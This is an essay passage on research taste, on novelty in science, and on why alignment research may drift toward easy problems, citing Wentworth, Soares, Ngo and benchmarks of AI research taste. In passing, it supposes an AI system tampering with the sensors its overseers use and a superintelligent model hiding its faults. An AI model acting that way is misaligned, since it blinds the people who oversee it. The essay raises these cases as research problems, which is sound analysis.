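Riskier papers were cited more in their first three years. Papers with only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. But risky projects are more likely to produce no paper. For someone who wants as many citations as possible, a project with a new chemical is worth trying only if its chance of producing a paper is at least 65% (8.38/12.90) of a safe project's. If 90% of safe projects lead to a paper, about 58% of these risky ones would have to. Foster and colleagues doubt that so many do. They also found that winners of 137 scientific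 prizes had made risky choices more often than other scientists, which suggests that some people give up a steady career for a chance at a great discovery.

Novelty works best in small doses. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013), the researchers looked at which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They called a paper highly conventional if its typical pair of journals was a more familiar combination than in most papers. They called it novel if its most unusual pairs occurred together less often than chance would predict. These are the shares of papers that ended up among the 5% most cited:

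| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that built mostly on familiar work and added something unusual did best. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Isaac Newton used his new calculus to develop his theory of gravity but presented it in traditional geometry.

The size of a field also affects how readily new work displaces old. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The correlation between a subject's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next was about 0.25 in subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. The paper also measured disruption. A paper is disruptive, roughly, if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. The share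 of disruptive papers was 49% in the smaller subjects and 13% in the larger ones.

Chu and Evans propose that overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so researchers tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that are hard to connect to them. They found that field size had an effect even after accounting for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes.

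### AI and the range of topics

AI may make this concentration worse. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, using a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

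The study measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than the others. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study, so more people were following up a popular result without building on each other's work.

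The amount of data available was the best predictor of where scientists used AI. Funding and the earlier impact of a topic made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that this pattern moves science "under the lamp post", away from questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a different method on 227 million works and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in a few topics. Other evidence is less clear. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that in some settings AI has drawn attention to neglected areas.

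A narrowing of 4.63% is also small, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused it. They left out computer science and mathematics, so their figures don't cover alignment research. But the AI agents that Anthropic set to work on sycophancy also stayed close to an existing approach.

### What citations leave out

Like remembered breakthroughs, these data leave out the failures, both the projects that never led to a paper and the scientists who took the same risks as the prizewinners but didn't succeed. Nobody can work out from such data how often taking those risks leads to success.

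Citations also measure attention, which isn't the same as importance. The biomedical study counted citations for three years and the study of journal pairs for eight, but physicists took nearly 20 years to find the proper use of Yang–Mills theory. A repeated link between two chemicals could also come from a researcher who lacked ideas or from one who was carefully checking an earlier result. A database records both the same way, although science depends on such checks.

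### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the drift towards easy problems has taken over alignment. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth calls this habit "streetlighting" and explains it with an imaginary pair of researchers:

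1. Alice and Bob have similar training and get short grants. Alice chooses *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence that people can see is misleading. Bob chooses debate.
2. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. Bob has some small but tangible results.
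3. Alice moves into AI governance. In other versions of the story she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob carries on, and his funders keep paying him.
4. The same thing happens to many other newcomers, until most of the people left in the field are working on problems like Bob's.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 people enter the field and split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones produce enough results to continue. After one year, 10 people are still working on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two years, 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94% of those left work on easy problems, even though the newcomers had no preference.

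Nobody in this story has to be lazy or dishonest. But as Wentworth acknowledges, the argument would work equally well if Bob's problem were the right one to study. It shows how a field could neglect its most important problems, not that alignment has. He mostly assumes it has and refers readers elsewhere for the evidence.

He adds a psychological explanation. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them unable to tell whether a fix had worked. She briefly wonders whether anybody could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she finds a reason for her choice, such as that partial progress is useful or that future AI systems will handle the rest.

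This part of the argument is weaker because Wentworth treats Carol's reasons as excuses without asking whether they are true. Someone who flinches from a hopeless-looking problem will often give the same reasons as someone who sensibly postpones it. Partial progress is sometimes useful, as it was when Alpöge and Claude solved a toy case on the way to the Riemann hypothesis.

Wentworth also suspects that AI companies select for convenient ideas. He imagines a chief executive who hears from two safety experts and adopts the views of the one whose theory permits racing ahead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment, testing and evaluation, with much less on policy or risks that appear after release. This fits Wentworth's suspicion, but companies are also well placed to do testing because they have the most capable models.

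### Efforts that do not add up

Nate Soares of MIRI has described a different problem, which is that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". A team four times as large wouldn't finish in anything like a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer with a promising idea tends to set off in a new direction. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and Paul Christiano's don't speed each other up, and adding Wentworth doesn't speed up either. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to combine their efforts, without success.

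He considers this normal for a young field, but it worries him because time may be short. If every approach takes 30 years, starting more of them doesn't produce an answer sooner. He accepts that real approaches would differ in length, in which case adding people helps, though each addition helps less than the last. Suppose all the approaches start together and each takes between 10 and 50 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. The first success comes after 30 years on average with one approach, 18 with four and 14 with nine.

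Soares was reporting his impression of the few people who lead new programmes. He and Wentworth, who pictures a crowd under one streetlight, could both be right, because leaders may go in different directions while newcomers gather around problems where results accumulate. Results accumulate most easily when people share a task and a way to score it, as they did with ImageNet. A funder who wants each project to build on the last therefore has a respectable reason to choose Bob.

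Resolution's founders are trying to make separate approaches fit together, but the organisation is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether Soares was too pessimistic.

### What alignment researchers publish

The most detailed count of safety papers comes from researchers with a different concern. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, wanted to know whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, and found 2,182 papers on it. These are some of the topics:

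| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
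| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |

About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of the total in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. This is roughly what Wentworth's argument predicts. However, companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people during those years, so there was also a practical need for research on how to stop the chatbots from giving dangerous answers.

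Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the number stayed about the same, at roughly six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The share fell because almost all the growth was in other topics.

The count has large gaps because it covers only the main programmes of academic conferences, and alignment researchers publish a good deal on forums and company websites. The models also read only titles and abstracts. The result also depends on how broadly safety is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a broader definition and found that reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and adapting to unfamiliar data were prominent.

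A topic's name also doesn't show how hard the work is. Wentworth doesn't consider interpretability, the largest category, a typical case of streetlighting. He has said it might plausibly solve the core problems of alignment if researchers had about ten times as long as he expects them to have. Red-teaming and alignment training, which together make up 38% of the papers, are closer to what he means by streetlighting. But a paper in those categories might concern a routine attack or a deep problem with how models learn goals.

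### The case for Bob

Wentworth's critics can point to the probes and training methods that have already come from work on tractable problems. None of these solves the problem of a superintelligent system that hides its faults, but people working on that problem will probably need tools like these and the data that come with them.

One reply is that experts can be badly wrong about which work leads to the hard problem, as they were with language models. Many experts once dismissed these models as shallow imitators that had made no progress on real understanding, and thought that making them larger was a distraction, but larger models turned out to be far more capable. Wentworth answers by asking whether a piece of work will still matter once somebody has solved the rest of the problem and many other things have changed. The question is sensible, but people in 2019 would have struggled to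 answer it for language models.

The critics' own record is another difficulty. MIRI's main research push largely failed, and nobody has yet used Wentworth's theorems about natural latents to align an AI system. Wentworth could fairly reply that hard problems yield few early results, which is his point. But unproductive work also yields few results, so a lack of them is consistent with either. His argument would be stronger if he named in advance a sign of progress on the hard problems that others could recognise.

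Alice may also have given up too early. Einstein needed eight years to get from his first ideas about gravity to general relativity, and Alice had a few months. Bob's topic may be more promising than the story implies. A theoretical objection to debate, such as that a long argument can hide an error, can show that the method fails in the worst case, but that doesn't mean people couldn't repair it or combine it with other methods.

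Finally, researchers disagree about what the central problem is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. According to the paper, safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a problem of control, and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

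Silva and Oduro think the neglected problem is harm that AI already does. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups. Several studies showed that filters for toxic language harm people who speak African American English, but their authors presented this as a matter of ethics. Wentworth would probably not call such harm the core of alignment. Like Silva and Oduro, he thinks the field studies too much of what is easy to measure on a model, but he draws a nearly opposite conclusion about what it should study instead.

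### Copying and avoiding difficulty

Researchers who copy an earlier success can still take on hard problems. Le Verrier applied the reasoning that had led to Neptune's discovery to Mercury, where the calculations were as demanding as any in astronomy. Alpöge and Claude copied Stepanov's proof and settled one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Original work can also avoid difficulty, as when someone invents a benchmark for a fault that was never hard to fix.

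Wentworth's charge is mainly that researchers avoid difficult problems, and his story of Alice and Bob would support it even if every project were completely original. His remedy involves more copying. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and has explained that people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing an analogy with something they know and borrowing its tools. That is how he came to apply thermodynamics to human concepts. But such skill doesn't guarantee good choices, since particle physicists had plenty of it and still spent decades working on superpartners, which nobody has found.

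Copying probably matters more later. Once Bob has published, the next newcomer can reuse his code and benchmark, and reviewers already know what a good paper on the subject looks like. The mechanism Chu and Evans describe then favours papers that resemble his. So the preference for quick results helps determine which template a field adopts, and copying then spreads that template through the field.

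Replication, a useful kind of copying, seems to be scarce in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication of its central claim. Ten papers are a tiny sample, but if the field were simply too imitative, researchers would often repeat one another's experiments.

The two faults need different remedies. A researcher who has copied the wrong template needs to find out whether the new problem has the feature that the template depends on. Somebody who avoids a hard problem because they might have nothing to show needs time and a secure income. Foster and colleagues suggest giving scientists job security that doesn't depend on early productivity, and funding people instead of projects. Resolution's large grant gives some alignment theorists a version of this, and it shows that funders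 don't always abandon Alice. But funders still have to tell her apart from somebody who will never get anywhere, and neither may have any results for several years.

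## What marks good research taste, and can it be tested?

*Research taste* is the skill of telling which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing before the outcome is known. A funder judges it when choosing between two researchers who have no results yet. Scientists have long given one another advice about taste, and recently they have also tried to measure it, partly because AI companies want systems that can choose their own experiments.

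### Learning to choose

The best-known advice on research taste comes from *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming that drew on his 30 years at Bell Labs. He used to eat lunch there with the chemists. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and later which of those problems they were working on. Then he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wasn't likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him at the table. One chemist, who went on to run his department, later told Hamming that the question had stayed with him all summer. This is only one success, and Hamming picked it out afterwards.

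Hamming called a problem important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. He excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which would have enormous consequences, because nobody knew how to begin. By this standard, Alice's problem in John Wentworth's story becomes important only when she finds a reasonable way to approach it, and Bob still has to explain where his results lead.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that taste is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year. His exercises give faster but less reliable feedback. One is to list ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to notice when someone else tries an idea you had and compare the result with what you expected.

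A student doing the first exercise may learn to predict the mentor's opinions instead of how research turns out. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, told Olah that most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that people had called most of his best work useless at first. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice.

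Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses "taste" more broadly, to include judging which surprising results to follow up and which experiment would give a clear answer. He compares acquiring it to training a neural network, which needs a lot of data. A researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing, so judgement about problems develops more slowly. Nanda advises people to predict what a paper found before reading the results, or what a mentor will say before asking, then write the prediction down and work out why any wrong ones were wrong. He also warns that people tend to become confident before they are accurate, and that taste often carries over badly from other fields. Poor carryover is a problem for alignment because it recruits many people from physics, mathematics and machine learning.

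"Taste" therefore covers at least three skills, and a person can have one without the others. Sebastian Ruder showed taste in problems when he argued that language researchers should train networks to predict the next word. Levent Alpöge showed taste in methods when he modelled his attack on the Riemann hypothesis on Stepanov's proof instead of Weil's. Einstein could still read a result very well in 1918, when he saw at once that Weyl's theory contradicted the sharp colours of atomic light, but he then spent decades on a method that had no such evidence to guide it. (Technique is different again. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah compares it to a chemist's skill with pipettes.)

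### Must a breakthrough sound like one?

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a rule for judging alignment ideas. Anyone who has made an important breakthrough on a hard scientific problem, he argues, should be able to explain its key insight compellingly. Listeners don't have to believe the idea solves the problem, only that it would be a big insight if true. His best examples are Einstein's ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration.

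Ngo then applied the rule to alignment. Some researchers hope to make AI systems easier to supervise by dividing complex tasks into parts that people can check. Ngo replied that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the hard part is saying how to divide the task, and he saw little progress on that. Stuart Russell has proposed that an AI system will accept correction if it is uncertain about what people want. Ngo didn't believe this, but he praised Russell for stating the idea so clearly that their disagreement was obvious.

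He was this strict because he thinks partial fixes won't solve the problem. In his view, the training that makes a system generally intelligent also tends to make it misaligned, so someone who keeps adjusting a proposal without a powerful insight is more likely to end up with a flaw they can't see than with no flaw. Ngo asked researchers to say which part of a proposal addresses the hard part of the problem, or to admit that the proposal would help only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

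Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that the rule would eliminate the "productive mistakes" that lead to great insights. He predicted that most of Ngo's examples would turn out to have relied on an earlier idea that didn't look like the right kind of thing. He also accused Ngo of a double standard. Ngo had judged Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories, but had considered Alan Turing's machines as they were before anyone had done anything interesting with them, and had listed them as a possible exception to the rule.

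Ngo answered that Darwin and Einstein had their insights first and then took years to develop them. Einstein's case supports him, since Einstein had connected gravity with acceleration by 1907, eight years before he finished general relativity. But Ngo also named quantum mechanics as another possible exception, because physicists at first saw quantisation as a trick to make the equations work. Language models are a more recent one, since few experts saw a big insight in making them larger.

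The rule is more useful for judging a claimed solution than for deciding what to try. A reader in the same discussion suggested roughly this, and Ngo seemed to take a similar view in his replies to Shimi. Ngo said he liked productive mistakes and would be happy if researchers who were making little progress said that their direction was the best they had. Newcomers could then tell a guess from a claimed solution without spending months on it.

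Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that a history of scientific insights is the wrong guide for alignment, because alignment is an attempt to make something, not to understand something that exists. "Spaceflight was a hard problem, but was solved without a special, compelling insight," he wrote, and computers improved the same way, from vacuum tubes to microscopic circuits. Engineers usually succeed by improving many components and combining them, so he thought it was a mistake to ask which part solves the hard problem.

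MIRI had used spaceflight to argue nearly the opposite, that nobody should expect to reach the moon without Newton's physics. Both arguments are incomplete, because rocket engineers improved engines, fuel and guidance piece by piece, but they already had Newton's laws, and they could see when a rocket failed and build another. Drexler's comparison works for the parts of alignment where failures are visible and survivable. Ngo accepted that alignment might be mostly engineering, so his disagreement with Drexler is over how much of the problem is engineering.

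Ngo's rule also copies the shape of earlier breakthroughs. He noticed that many famous solutions came with an insight that takes only a few words to explain, and he asked for the same from solutions to a new problem. His examples are mostly remembered successes, and he didn't count the compelling insights that failed. The comma-free genetic code would have passed his test, since it would have been a wonderful discovery if it had been true. Drexler also draws on remembered successes, but from engineering.

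### Scoring taste by results

The most direct way to measure taste is to let people and machines make choices and look at the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. A model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model can continue until it has used 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, or until 120 hours have passed. Every model works with the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

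They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computation counts as having twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the experts, but its lead could be slight or very large.

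By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have been doubling more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no sudden acceleration. The two measures can differ this much if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 50 points after 10 hours of computation, 55 after 20 and 60 after 40. A model that is always five points ahead reaches 60 after 20 hours, so a five-point lead counts as double the taste, and a ten-point lead would count as four times the taste.

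TasteVal gives everyone the problem, so it measures taste in choosing methods and interpreting results. Models seem to be weaker at choosing the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models have also had trouble recognising when a result counts against their initial hypothesis. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Ding and Li tested language models in simulated discovery settings. The models could extend known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Newer models may do better.

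### Scoring taste by opinion

Nobody can run an experiment to find out which of two alignment proposals would do more to make a future superintelligent system safe. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, published in August 2026, therefore tested whether AI models could predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer. They built the test in several steps:

1. They started with real proposals from an Anthropic fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out the questions behind them. Together with some questions they wrote themselves, this gave 45.
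2. The same model wrote 135 new proposals in response to these questions.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

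The discussions and filtering were necessary because, at first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among the confident judgements made after discussion. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

Recordings of the discussions show where the disagreements came from. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Rereading the proposal can fix the first kind of disagreement but wouldn't settle the other two.

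The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 people answered all 92 questions by tossing coins, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them scored 60% or more. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky: it improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model did clearly better than chance.

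Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. A model's estimate of which of two proposals people preferred could change by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was reversed. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

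The human judgements were also hasty. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, which is presumably less than someone would take to decide how to spend a year. One online commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion, and said that Fable 5 hadn't used much of its capacity either.

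With much more data, a model can learn to predict what scientists like. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked the authors of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own work. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They then trained a fairly small language model to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher:

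| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the reviewers judged complete papers and the model predicted one person's ratings. Still, it suggests that much of what scientists call taste follows patterns that a machine can learn.

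Not all of those patterns are good. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated such ideas as less novel. The chance that an idea was true also influenced them more than twice as much as its novelty. A model that predicted these preferences perfectly would reproduce the same caution, and a funder who used it to choose projects could make a field more conservative. An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench*, used how quickly papers gain citations as its standard. This avoids relying on a few individuals' judgments but rewards whatever is popular.

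### When nobody can check the answer

Models look better than experts on TasteVal and barely better than chance on TASTE partly because the two tests are scored differently. A model that disagrees with the experts on TasteVal can still win by getting a better result, whereas on TASTE the experts' preference is the right answer. If the experts preferred the better proposal in 80% of pairs, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 80% on TASTE, while one that copied every expert choice, including the mistakes, would score 100%. A low score could therefore, in principle, mean that a model has better taste than the experts, but the order effects make poor taste a much more likely explanation for current models.

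Experts can share a mistaken belief. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with five-fold symmetry in a metal alloy. This was impossible under the accepted theory of crystals, and his colleagues were hostile for years. He won a Nobel Prize 29 years later. A test based on expert opinion in 1982 would have given him a low score, but other laboratories could repeat his measurement.

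Slow or uncertain feedback also limits how quickly a model can learn. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. In the search for better battery materials, a computer simulation takes hours and only estimates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and then somebody has to interpret the result. Developers can train a model on millions of checked proofs, but they can't get that many careful verdicts on alignment proposals.

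Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because the tests differ in other ways too. A model taking TasteVal sees the result of each experiment and can revise its conclusions, while one taking TASTE reads two proposals and has to choose between them. A result also helps only if the model interprets it correctly, and the models that Ding and Li tested missed anomalies that should have led them to revise their conclusions. Models seem to do best when somebody else has defined the problem and each attempt produces quick feedback. The AI agents that made progress on ten known alignment failures for Anthropic were working under those conditions too.

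### Signs that appear before the outcome

None of these tests measures whether a researcher will choose a good template from another field. But anyone can look at what researchers write down before they know the answer, and the cases in physics, biology, mathematics and machine learning suggest four habits to look for there. These habits are reasonable to ask about, but nobody has checked whether researchers who have them succeed more often.

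A researcher with good taste can name the essential ingredient of the earlier success and say what will replace it in the new problem. Ruder did this when he asked what an ImageNet for language would need, and Alpöge did it when he looked for a substitute for Stepanov's repeated zeros. This is close to Ngo's request that researchers say which part of a proposal solves the hard part of the problem, but the answer here doesn't have to sound profound. Naming the ingredient also shows what a project still lacks. Weil's followers, for example, knew that they needed a suitable surface and had not found one.

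They can also *say where the analogy should break*. Ngo borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who lists signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. Such a proof would show that some problems have no efficient solution even though their answers are easy to check. One candidate is 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of conditions that each offer three options. Computers can quickly solve 2SAT, the version with two options per condition. An argument that 3SAT is hard must therefore stop working for 2SAT, and Aaronson is suspicious of anyone who can't immediately explain why theirs does.

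Alignment researchers can use the same kind of check. Somebody who thinks a test can show that a model is honest should be able to describe a dishonest model that would fail it, and then build one. If the dishonest model passes, then passing is only weak evidence that other models are honest. *Zoom In* similarly stated what would count against each of its claims about neural networks, so later researchers could argue about evidence instead of the comparison with cells.

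A quick early test can save years of work. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he spent years learning Bayesian machine learning and understood only at the end why he thought it would never work. He now believes that some validating experiments should come before theory. In mathematics, a smaller problem can serve as the experiment, as the toy setting did for the Riemann hypothesis.

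The small test has to contain the difficulty that matters. Google's image transformer did poorly in a small trial because it needed more data. In alignment, the more common danger is that a method works on a small model because the model is too weak to deceive anyone. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whose advice Olah quotes, suggests looking for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if the result won't sound impressive. Alignment researchers would learn more from a small experiment in which a model has both the ability and a reason to hide something than from a larger one in which it has neither.

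Finally, a researcher can *state in advance what would make them stop*. The simplest SU(5) theory predicted the proton's lifetime, which gave researchers a stopping point, but supersymmetry in its general form had none. Olah warns that researchers often end up working on a problem by circumstance and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives and asking which they would choose if they were starting again.

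Few published papers describe abandoned attempts, so researchers can't easily learn from papers when to stop. Those attempts can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a program on records that included failed attempts to make crystals, most of which would normally have stayed in laboratory notebooks. The program was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

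A stopping point can also keep someone from giving up too soon. If Alice and her funders had agreed at the start on a three-year term and on what she should understand by the end of the first year, they would have had no reason to conclude from a few months without results that she had failed.
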